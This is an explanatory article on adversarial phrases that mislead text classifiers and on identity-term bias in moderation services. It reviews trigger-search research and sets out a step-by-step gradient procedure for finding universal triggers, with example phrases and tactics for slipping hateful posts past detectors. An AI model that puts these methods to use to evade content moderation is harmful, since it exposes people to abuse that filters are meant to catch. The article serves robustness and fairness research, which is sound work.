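# Adversarial phrases in text classification: how short phrases cause errors and biased predictions, and how they are used to test and reduce bias

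## Text classifiers and the phrases that mislead them

A text classifier is a computer model that labels a piece of writing, for example as toxic or harmless, positive or negative, or pass or fail. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled, and it learns statistical links between words and labels that it then applies to new writing. Some of these links are unreliable, so a few words with no bearing on the correct label can change the output. Researchers who look for such words and insert them on purpose call them adversarial phrases. Unreliable links can also cause harm when nobody is attacking the classifier. For example, a classifier may give a harmless sentence a high toxicity score merely because the sentence contains the word "gay" or "Muslim". Research on adversarial phrases therefore concerns both security and fairness.

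Content moderation is the best-known use of these models. Platforms and publishers send comments to commercial services, which return scores for hate speech, threats and similar categories. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five such services, reports that one of them, Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Companies also place classifiers between a chatbot and its users. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank that wants to check each reply for anything resembling financial advice before a customer sees it, because it could be liable for such advice.

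Texas also uses automated scoring in its state exams. According to the Texas Education Agency, an engine scores students' longer written answers first, and at least a quarter of them then go to human scorers. The Texas Tribune reported that this arrangement began in December 2023. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, found that thousands of reading results rose after people rescored the written answers. This is evidence that the engine's scores differed from those of human scorers, but it doesn't show whether particular phrases contributed to the difference.

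### From words to a label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes, each of them a word or a piece of one. It replaces every token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and combines the embeddings into a raw score for each label, called a logit. A further function turns the logits into probabilities. With only two labels a single logit z is enough, and the probability is

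p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher logits give higher probabilities. The classifier then compares the probability with a threshold to choose a label.

In commercial moderation, the customer usually sets the threshold and decides whether a text that exceeds it is deleted, placed behind an age barrier or sent to a human moderator. A model that scores texts well can still classify them badly if the threshold is badly placed. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of sentences in which the hatefulness is mostly implied. Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, which is respectable, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

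The simplest text classifier is linear. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights of the words present, plus a constant, to get the logit. Modern classifiers are not linear, because a word's contribution depends on its neighbours, but the linear model is close enough to show what a misleading phrase does. Suppose a film review has a logit of 2.0, which gives it a 0.88 probability of being positive. Adding a phrase with a total weight of −3.5 lowers the logit to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, so the label flips to negative even though the reviewer's opinion has not changed. The phrase lowers every review's logit by the same amount, so it flips every review labelled positive with a logit below 3.5, or a probability below about 0.97.

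### When a flipped label is an error

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it without changing its correct label. A trigger phrase is a short sequence of words that pushes a classifier towards a particular label when added to a text. A universal trigger is a single phrase that works on many inputs, including inputs that were not used to find it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used a search guided by the model's gradients to find one for a small sentiment classifier. Placing the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A backdoor can look much the same from outside, but someone plants it by tampering with the training data, which Wallace and colleagues did not do.

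A changed prediction is evidence of an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. If someone adds "terrible" to a glowing review and the prediction turns negative, the classifier may be right. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues used a word list to keep sentiment words out of their search. The condition is easier to meet with images, since a slight change to a photograph's pixels rarely alters what it shows, but *Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out that text offers no such guarantee. A change is label-preserving if people judge that the correct answer is still the same. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) distinguishes this from preserving the meaning. An irrelevant sentence at the end of a review adds to its meaning but may leave its label unchanged.

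Published attacks preserve the label a human reader would give less often than their success rates suggest. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 readers both unaltered texts and texts from nine attacks that substitute words to defeat sentiment classifiers. The readers gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts but to only 71.86% of the altered ones. For the TextFooler attack, the figure was 85.9%, which was not statistically different from that for unaltered text. For CLARE, which uses a language model to choose new words, it was 55.4%, little better than chance.

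CLARE is among the strongest attacks when measured only by flipped predictions. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues measured a 90.0% success rate for it on film reviews, against a classifier built on the language model BERT. A good part of that success probably consists of reviews whose sentiment really had changed, judging by how Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers answered when shown texts that CLARE had produced against a smaller relative of BERT. Edits written by hand do no better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human edits that flipped a prediction kept the original sentiment, against up to 93% for TextFooler. It is easier to argue that a text keeps its sentiment when a phrase is added than when words are substituted, because every word of the original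 is still there.

All of these methods are usually evaluated by their attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction an attack can flip. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) distinguishes this from accuracy after attack, which also reflects the mistakes the model made before the attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 72 of those 90 predictions, the attack success rate is 80% and the accuracy after attack is 18%. Neither number measures whether the altered texts kept their true labels, so without a check by human readers, the success rate is best treated as an upper limit.

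Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. A white-box attack uses the model's internal weights and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an embedding shifted slightly. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which may be the full scores or just the label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers black-box attacks more practical and justifies studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Some automated black-box methods need thousands of queries for a single text, although the people in the 2021 comparison needed an average of 10.9.

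A phrase found on one model or task can also work against another, which is called transfer. Transfer makes the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks less clear in practice, because an attacker who cannot inspect a commercial service can train a substitute, search it with full access, and then try the resulting phrase on the service. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers transferred to other models in every task they studied.

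### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" has two meanings in this literature. The first is reliance on words that are irrelevant to the label. Wallace and colleagues use this meaning when they write of "dataset biases", or spurious correlations, which are links between a word and a label that hold in the training data but give no reason for the label. The second is unequal treatment of groups, or unintended bias, where predictions or error rates differ systematically depending on the group a text mentions or comes from. A classifier misled by "zoning tapping fiennes" relies on irrelevant words but does not treat any group unequally. Unequal treatment can also have causes other than reliance on irrelevant words, such as training labels shaped by the labellers' own stereotypes.

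Often, though, the unequal treatment comes from reliance on irrelevant words, as the linear classifier shows. Suppose the label is now "toxic" and a harmless sentence contains an identity term (a word that names a social group) with a weight of zero. The sentence's toxicity logit is −1.0, which gives a probability of 0.27. Replacing the term with another identity term that has a weight of 1.2 raises the logit to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. The second term may have a higher weight because it occurred mostly in abuse in the training data. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the second sentence but not the first, although they differ only in the group they mention. Two such sentences form a counterfactual pair, and many tests for unequal treatment are built from these pairs.

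The identity term in this example has the same arithmetic effect as a trigger phrase, but nobody added it to deceive anyone, and the writer cannot leave it out without changing the subject. Words with negative weights cause the opposite error. If a hateful sentence has a logit of 0.8, its toxicity probability is 0.69. Adding a pleasant word with a weight of −1.2 lowers the probability to 0.40, and the sentence passes.

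Hartmann and colleagues found both errors in the commercial services, which they tested between March and August 2024. They estimated each word's contribution to the wrong decisions by masking words and recording how the score changed. On OpenAI's service, "gay" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to harmless text being flagged, while "lucky" and "health" helped hateful text avoid being flagged. Google's text moderation service did worst on some tests. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

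Exchanging one group name for another changed the scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. This is expected from the formula for the probability. Adding a term with a weight of 1.2 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.55 in a sentence with a logit of −1.0, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 in one with a logit of 3.0, because the probability is already close to its maximum of 1.

When Hartmann and colleagues checked a sample of the errors by hand, neutral sentences containing an identity term made up from 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false alarms. Positive words accounted for 4% to 9% of the misses, far less than hatred that was only implied. Google's service wrongly flagged much harmless text about Muslims, yet swapping the identity term did not produce the large shift that the auditors had expected. They suspect that other words common in text about Muslims, such as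 "Islam", contributed to the errors. A test that swaps only the group name would miss such an effect.

### Early experiments

Adversarial examples for text are older than the neural networks researchers now test with them. NIST traces their use against spam filters, which were then linear classifiers, to two papers from 2004. It credits Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) with pioneering their use against neural networks that process text. The systems tested in that paper and in the 2018 hate-speech study are now outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

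Jia and Liang studied programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a sentence to each paragraph, called a distractor, that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The distractor gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program's answer changed from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen programs, the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers' F1 score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when they saw one randomly chosen distractor per paragraph, which is good evidence that the distractors didn't change the correct answers.

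Retraining one program on similar distractors raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but the program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of the paragraph. When Jia and Liang moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained program scored 39.2.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) appended between 10 and 50 harmless words to hateful posts and tested seven hate-speech detectors on them. Such detectors are particularly vulnerable to this attack. Adding hateful words to an ordinary post makes it hateful, but an attacker can add harmless words to a hateful post without changing its true label. One detector's F1 score on hateful posts (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) fell from 0.70 to 0.15, and retraining on posts altered in the same way brought it back to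 0.69.

The result that gave the paper its title needs more caution, because it combined two changes. Gröndahl and colleagues added the word "love" to hateful posts and also deleted the spaces between the other words, and the scores of all five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or below. Deleting the spaces had been enough by itself to bring the scores down that far, because a word-based detector treats a post without spaces as one unknown token. They added "love" to make sure that this token did not tip a detector towards the hateful label, and chose the word by intuition, guessing that it would be rare in hateful posts. Two character-based detectors were less affected, with scores falling from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The combination also worked on the 2018 version of Perspective, where nine insulting sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 all fell below 0.40. The service closes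 on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

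## Finding trigger phrases with the model's gradients

Gröndahl and colleagues chose the word "love" by intuition. An attacker with white-box access can search for phrases systematically. Testing every phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases and each test means running the classifier on a whole batch of texts. Gradients make the search practical by estimating, with little computation, which words are worth testing.

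### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) described the estimate that most of these searches build on. It predicts changes in the loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives a chosen label a high probability p. The loss is usually −ln p, so it is about 2.5 when p is 0.08 and about 0.5 when p is 0.61.

The gradient at a token's embedding is a list of numbers, one for each number in the embedding. Each gives the rate at which the loss would change if that entry of the embedding rose slightly. If a token with embedding e′ takes the place of a token with embedding e, the loss changes by approximately

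(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient and the dot stands for multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats the slope of the loss as constant all the way from e to e′.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the attacker wants the label "negative" and the loss towards that label is 2.5. The current token has the embedding (0, 0), the gradient there is (0.5, −2.0), and there are three candidates to replace the token:

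- (1, 0) scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−2.0) = 0.5.
- (0, 1) scores 0 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2.0) = −2.0.
- (−1, 0.5) scores −1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2.0) = −1.5.

The candidate (0, 1) has the lowest score. If the estimate were exact, this token would lower the loss from 2.5 to 0.5 and raise the probability of "negative" from 0.08 to 0.61.

The estimate is seldom exact, because the slope changes between the old word and its replacement. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) compares estimated and actual changes in a small sentiment classifier's loss. The estimates had the right sign but were far too small. In one case the estimated change was −0.0012, but the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782, about 300 times as much. In two others the actual change was about 11 and 24 times the estimate. Part of the gap may come from the paper's formula, which leaves out the current token's embedding.

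An attacker can use estimates of the wrong size if they rank the candidates correctly. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested the ranking on models that match search queries to documents, which are not classifiers but are open to the same kind of attack. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, and the best token was in the top ten 58% of the time. Attackers therefore get better results by using the gradient to make a shortlist and then measuring the real loss for each word on it. If the measured losses in the example were 1.4 for (0, 1) and 1.1 for (−1, 0.5), the search would keep (−1, 0.5), although the estimate had ranked it second.

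HotFlip was primarily an attack on single characters. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the model to score every possible swap at every position, whereas an exact search needs a forward pass for each swap. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed a classifier's answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Such edits hardly affected people, whose median accuracy at sorting the news items was 87.49% on unaltered texts and 85.71% on altered ones.

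Swapping whole words is more likely to change a text's correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two swaps could change the classifier's prediction for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### From one swap to a universal phrase

Wallace and colleagues turned the estimate into a search for universal triggers. To flip positive reviews to negative, the search goes as follows:

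1. Choose a length for the trigger, fill it with a neutral word ("the the the"), and put it in front of every text in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Run the classifier on the batch and average the loss towards the label "negative".
3. Compute the gradient of this average loss at each word of the trigger. The reviews themselves stay fixed.
4. For each position in the trigger, score every word in the vocabulary with (e′ − e) · ∇L and shortlist the words with the lowest scores. Wallace and colleagues shortlisted 20 words for sentiment.
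5. Working from left to right, try the shortlisted words in the trigger and measure the real loss on the batch. Keep the best version, or the best few, and go on to the next position. Keeping several versions at once is called beam search.
6. Repeat from step 2 with further batches until the trigger stops improving.

The averaging in step 2 makes the phrase universal, since a word that works on only one review hardly changes the average. Testing a shortlist of words at each position, instead of taking the word the gradient ranked first, greatly improved the results, which is consistent with the ranking errors that Su and colleagues found. Keeping several versions of the trigger brought little or no improvement for classifiers. Searches from different random starting phrases ended with similar losses, so a classifier has many effective triggers. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers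 on one set of texts and measured their effect on another.

The search doesn't need real reviews, so an attacker who has the model can find triggers without its training data. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first used the gradient to write artificial texts that a sentiment classifier labelled with high confidence, such as strings of words including "energizes", "captivated" and "enthrall". They then ran the trigger search on these texts. The trigger they found lowered accuracy on real positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger found with real data.

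### Results on sentiment and inference

This search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which pushes the classifier to label positive reviews as negative, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which does the reverse and cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

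These figures are for a classifier with a fixed embedding for each word. Wallace and colleagues also attacked one built on ELMo, a system whose embeddings depend on the surrounding words. Because ELMo has no fixed list of word embeddings to choose from, they searched over characters and added one made-up four-character word, "u^{b". It lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. The effect is smaller than for the first classifier, but it is clearly an error because such a string can hardly express an opinion about a film.

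The largest effects were in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of each hypothesis in SNLI, the standard dataset for this task, from Stanford. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from an average of 89.94% across three models to 0.55%. With the word "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Accuracy fell by 64 to 81 percentage points on neutral pairs, but by only 8 to 19 points on contradiction pairs. The researchers trace much of this pattern to word statistics in the training data.

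To test transfer, they used the gradients of two of the three models and kept the third, which was built on ELMo, out of the search. The third model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell by 90 points, slightly more than the other two models' accuracy did. This transfer is impressive, but it was between similar models. All three had learned from the same dataset, and the third shared its design with one of the others. On sentiment, Singla and colleagues applied triggers from a model with fixed embeddings to an ELMo model and lowered its accuracy from about 86% to between 32% and 35%.

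### Phrases that read naturally

A trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to filter out because its words are rare. They appear an average of 14 times each in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that would be harder to spot.

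Song and colleagues used a text generator, trained on a large collection of English sentences, that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search adjusts these numbers instead of swapping words. It follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to shift the numbers so that the phrase causes more errors. It keeps them within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces poor English when they stray too far. The researchers ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, then chose the trigger with the best balance between low classifier accuracy and fluency, which they measured with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

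The natural triggers were somewhat weaker than the unnatural ones. The phrase "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered a small classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%, while an eight-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search lowered it to 15.5%. On negative reviews, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 8.6%, compared with 2.9% for the older search. The gap was wider for shorter phrases. With three words, the natural trigger "but neither the" lowered accuracy on positive reviews only to 43.0%, while the older search lowered it to 18.9%.

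Song and colleagues also asked people to compare their new natural triggers with older ones. When the triggers were shown alone, 78% of raters found the new one more natural and 11% chose the older one. When the triggers were attached to a real text, the figures were 61% and 22%. Raters who judged texts one at a time called 83% of unaltered texts natural, compared with 44% of those with new triggers and 23% of those with older triggers, so the new triggers are harder to notice but still often make a text seem unnatural.

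The phrases also transferred between quite different models. Triggers that Song and colleagues found on their small classifier lowered the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

### What the gradient adds

An attacker could also draw words at random, measure the loss for each phrase and keep the best one. This method uses only the model's outputs, so comparing it with a gradient search shows how much of the attack's success comes from the gradient. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, using Wallace and colleagues' published code. On positive film reviews, the gradient search lowered accuracy from 0.910 to 0.086 with "sucks lifeless lifeless", and random sampling lowered it to 0.113 with "pointless sooooo lifeless". The fractions correspond to 444 reviews, so the two triggers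 differ by only 12 reviews. On negative reviews the gap was wider, with accuracy at 0.093 for the gradient search and 0.203 for random sampling.

They also tried to make the phrases fluent by allowing only common sequences of parts of speech and penalising phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Random sampling under these rules produced "next worthless misbegotten", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 0.090. The gradient search under the same rules reduced it to 0.04 with phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The lower figures must come from differences in how thoroughly each search explored the possibilities, not from fluency making triggers stronger, because a rule that excludes phrases cannot improve the best phrase available.

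Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison but excluded a list of sentiment words from the triggers, and the gradient made much more difference. The table shows the accuracy (%) that remained with three-word triggers from each kind of search.

| Texts under attack | No trigger | Best random phrase | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, sentiment words allowed (Arockiaraj and colleagues) | 91.0 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
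| Negative reviews, sentiment words allowed (Arockiaraj and colleagues) | 89.3 | 20.3 | 9.3 |
| Positive reviews, listed sentiment words excluded (Song and colleagues) | 89.0 | 49.2 | 18.9 |
| Negative reviews, listed sentiment words excluded (Song and colleagues) | 82.6 | 32.8 | 9.1 |
| SNLI entailment pairs (Song and colleagues) | 89.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| SNLI neutral pairs (Song and colleagues) | 86.5 | 17.4 | 0.1 |
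| SNLI contradiction pairs (Song and colleagues) | 79.8 | 61.5 | 47.2 |

The gradient helps most when effective words are rare. If the attacker may use obvious words like "lifeless" and "pointless", random sampling soon finds one that works. When those words are excluded, effective ones are harder to find by chance, and the gradient helps locate them. On entailment pairs, almost any odd word works, so the gradient adds nothing. Arockiaraj and colleagues found by random sampling that the single word "sisters" lowered accuracy on these pairs to 0.6%.

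The comparison probably overstates the gradient's advantage a little, because the random search in Song and colleagues' experiment measured only 256 phrases, which is much less work than their own method required. A longer random search would narrow the gap, but it is unknown by how much.

Word statistics are another substitute for the gradient. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Eight tokens found by gradient search lowered its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Eight words typical of fair clauses in the training data, chosen without access to the model, lowered it only to about 60%. Attackers who can send the model many queries may not need gradients. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found universal phrases for Jev, a current commercial model that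 handles many classification tasks. The search used only the probabilities Jev returns and excluded words that name the subject of the question.

### Are the flipped labels errors?

Many of the strongest triggers may change the correct label of the text they are added to. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words, and their best triggers are insults. Adding "irredeemably disgusting garbage" before a sentence that praises a film makes the text mixed at best, and a reader who called it negative would not obviously be wrong. Even "bad bad bad", which takes no search to find, lowered accuracy to 0.378.

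However, people do write favourable reviews that begin with harsh words. One review, whose predicted label did not change when the insults were added, calls its film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" before praising it as heartwarming. A careful reader might likewise look past three rude words to the praise that follows, but this is a guess about readers that the accuracy figures cannot confirm.

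Using word lists to exclude sentiment words only partly works. Singla and colleagues removed sentiment words from their vocabulary and still got "useless endurance useless". Song and colleagues also used a list, and under the same restriction the older search returned "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews. The triggers from the original experiment, "zoning tapping fiennes" and "comedy comedy blutarsky", are much better evidence because neither indicates whether a film is good.

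For tasks that involve inference, a trigger can change the correct answer as well as the model's prediction. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked a fact-checking model that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Of the 18 strongest single-word triggers, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Adding "none" to the front of a true claim may well make it false, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

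They then added a second condition to the search, which favoured words that kept the claim's meaning close to the original. Only 1 of the 18 strongest triggers was now a negation, and the attack became much weaker. On claims that the evidence supports, triggers from the first search had reduced the model's F1 score from 0.938 to 0.060, but those from the second reduced it only to 0.702. Much of the original success therefore probably came from changing the claim's correct label, though the second condition may also have excluded some words that fooled the model without changing the label.

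The same objection applies to the SNLI results, including the fall to 0.55%. The word "nobody" can negate a hypothesis much as it negates a claim. Other triggers, such as "sad" and "championship", add a detail to the hypothesis. These two made one model label well over 90% of entailment pairs as neutral, which is defensible because a premise that never mentions a championship does not entail a hypothesis that does. The models may still be relying on crude word associations, but a change of label under such triggers doesn't prove it.

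The terms-of-service triggers are easier to defend. One, "may vote against", was inserted into a clause saying that Pinterest isn't liable for certain damages. It makes the sentence ungrammatical without restoring any of the user's rights. Still, Xu and colleagues asked the 19 people in their reader study to find the altered sentence, not to judge whether the clause was fair. Song and colleagues asked raters only whether the text sounded natural.

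The most useful control would be to have people label the complete text, including the trigger, without telling them the original label. They should also label unaltered texts, because readers disagree about those too. Dyrmishi and colleagues followed this design for word swaps, and *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, collected labels from five people for each of 5,581 altered texts. For triggers, a changed prediction would count as an error only if most readers chose the original label. The instructions would matter, because readers may answer "what does the writer think of the film?" differently from "is this text positive?" when the first three words look like someone else added them.

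Sentiment triggers also need to be compared with other phrases. If people rated "sucks lifeless lifeless" and another three-word insult as equally negative, but only the first flipped most reviews, the classifier would be reacting to something other than negativity. Neutral phrases of the same length would show how much inserting any phrase lowers accuracy. Measuring what the gradient contributes would require giving the random search the same computing time as the gradient search and running both several times.

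All the gradient results here come from small models. Song and colleagues' sentiment classifier had 8.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and their SNLI classifier had 14.5 million. The terms-of-service detector was a version of BERT, whose standard form has 110 million. Arockiaraj and colleagues' 2026 comparison repeats the 2019 set-up, so it adds little about newer models. The experiments show that small classifiers have universal triggers and that gradients find them efficiently. They did not measure how often such phrases would mislead the much larger language models now used for much of this classification.

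## Measuring how many predictions a single word can flip

A trigger search returns one strong phrase but doesn't show how many other words would have worked. *Single Word Change is All You Need*, by Xu and colleagues, tests every word in a classifier's vocabulary to find out. The paper also measures CLARE's success rate on film reviews. The journal *Expert Systems* published the final version in July 2025.

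The idea came from the output of existing attacks, which can change any number of words but often succeed by changing just one. Against a BERT classifier, 66% of CLARE's successful film-review examples and 39% of its news examples differed from the original by a single word. The same words also recurred across examples. For instance, inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology news.

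### Flip capability and robustness

Xu and colleagues define one measure for words and one for classifiers, both based on the sentences that the classifier labels correctly. They test a word w on a sentence by substituting it for each word in turn, one at a time. The word flips the sentence if at least one of these substitutions makes the prediction wrong. The flip capability of w, written κ(w), is the share of sentences that w flips. The robustness of the classifier, written ρ, is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the word does not flip the sentence.

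Suppose there are four sentences and a vocabulary of three words:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | flips | flips | no flip |
| Sentence 2 | flips | no flip | no flip |
| Sentence 3 | flips | no flip | no flip |
| Sentence 4 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Of the 12 pairs, 8 survive, so ρ is 8/12, or 0.67. The mean of the three κ values is 0.33, and 1 − 0.33 gives 0.67 again. This relation always holds. Let N be the number of sentences and V the number of words, and let A(i, j) be 1 if word j flips sentence i and 0 if it does not. The definitions are then

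κ(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, j)

ρ = (1/NV) Σⱼ Σᵢ (1 − A(i, j)).

Adding up the 1s over all NV pairs gives NV, so

ρ = 1 − (1/NV) Σⱼ Σᵢ A(i, j).

By the definition of κ, the inner sum over sentences equals N κ(j). The Ns cancel, which leaves

ρ = 1 − (1/V) Σⱼ κ(j),

or one minus the average flip capability.

The attack success rate, unlike ρ, is the share of sentences that an attacker can flip with at least one word. In the table, an attacker with all three words can flip three of the four sentences, a success rate of 75%. If word B flipped sentence 4 instead of sentence 1, the success rate would rise to 100%, but ρ would stay at 0.67. A high ρ can also hide a dangerous word, because ρ is an average. If one word out of 20,000 flipped every sentence and the others flipped none, ρ would be 99.995%, but anyone who knew that word could flip every sentence. It therefore makes sense to read ρ together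 with the highest values of κ.

### Estimating the measures at lower cost

Computing κ exactly is slow. The news items in the experiment average 43 words, and the vocabulary has about 20,000 words once punctuation and word fragments are removed, so each item has about 860,000 altered versions. Testing every version took 720 seconds per news item and 415 seconds per film review. Samples of about 1,000 texts took 197 and 115 hours respectively on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

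Xu and colleagues cut the cost with an algorithm that tests the most promising replacements first and stops when they no longer succeed. For each sentence it works as follows:

1. Replace one word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder that stands for a missing word. Run the classifier forward and backward to get p, the probability of the correct label, and g, the gradient of ln p at the mask's embedding. Do this for every position.
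2. For every vocabulary word at every position, estimate the new log probability of the correct label as ln p + (e′ − e) · g, where e′ is the word's embedding and e is the mask's. This is HotFlip's first-order approximation, with the mask as its starting point.
3. Sort the replacements from the lowest estimate to the highest and try them on the real classifier. Stop after m failures in a row, where m is normally 512.
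4. Try the words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label, each at its most promising position. Stop again after m failures in a row.

For a 43-word news item, the algorithm needs only 43 forward and backward passes to produce all 860,000 estimates. Most of the remaining computation is in the trials. On film reviews, the algorithm used an average of 12,242 queries per review, about 2% of what an exhaustive test would need. Xu and colleagues also tried taking the gradient from the unaltered sentence instead of the masked ones, but the results were further from the exact ρ for the same computing time.

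The algorithm counts a flip only when the classifier gives a wrong label, so a poor gradient estimate cannot create a false one. But it can miss flips because it stops early. Every estimated κ is therefore at or below its true value, and the estimated ρ, which is one minus the average κ, is at or above its true value. For the BERT news classifier, the estimate of ρ was 91.5% and the exact value was 90.9%. For film reviews, they were 86.4% and 83.8%. If the estimated and exact values came from the same texts, the algorithm missed about 7% of the flips on news and 16% on reviews, so the estimates somewhat overstate the classifiers' robustness.

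### Results for BERT

In the exhaustive test, 95% of the vocabulary words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the film reviews. The top 0.1%, about 20 words, could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. The 38.7% may be the minimum for that group, not the maximum, since Xu and colleagues also report a κ of 49% for "Linux" on news.

A ρ of 90.9% still means that about 1,800 different words can each flip the prediction for the average news item. For the average film review, the number is about 3,200.

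So many unrelated words can flip predictions probably partly because replacing a word also removes one. If "brilliant" is the only sign of approval in a short review, almost any substitute may flip the prediction, and the review may really have lost its positive sentiment. This would give nearly every word a minimum κ that has little to do with the word itself. Measuring how often the mask token alone flips a prediction would show how large that minimum is. The κ of "Linux" is so far above the values for ordinary words that removal can hardly explain it.

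According to Chandler in MIT's news story on the work, a tenth of one percent of the vocabulary could account for "almost half of all these reversals". The paper's figure is the share of texts that a word can flip, which is very different from a share of all flips. If about 3,200 words can flip the average review, the 20 words in the top 0.1% can account for at most 0.6% of the flips.

The words that flip the most predictions depend on the task. In news classification, seven of the top ten concern technology. Inserting "Linux" into a report about sport or business seldom makes it technology news, so most of these flips are real errors. For film reviews, the top ten are mostly negative words such as "never", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. When Xu and colleagues deleted each of these ten words from reviews that contained it, accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of them. The rest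 of the review usually gave enough evidence for the right label, yet inserting the same words into other reviews caused many errors.

Accuracy on ordinary text predicts ρ poorly. The table gives BERT's results on four tasks, all in percent except the length. Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack from the words with the highest κ.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy | Estimated ρ | SP-Attack success | CLARE success, one word changed | CLARE success, any number |
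|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 | 93.7 | 91.5 | 82.7 | 32.6 | 84.4 |
| Film reviews | 32 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| Film-review sentences (SST2) | 20 | 80.6 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 57.6 | 87.5 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 94.5 | 72.6 | 92.1 | 49.0 | 83.6 |

The hate-speech detector is the most accurate of the four classifiers and has the lowest ρ. On average, a single word flips about 27% of its correct predictions, compared with 8.5% for the news classifier. Text length may be one reason, because one word is a larger part of a 23-word post than of a 43-word news item, but four tasks are too few to separate the effect of length from that of their other differences.

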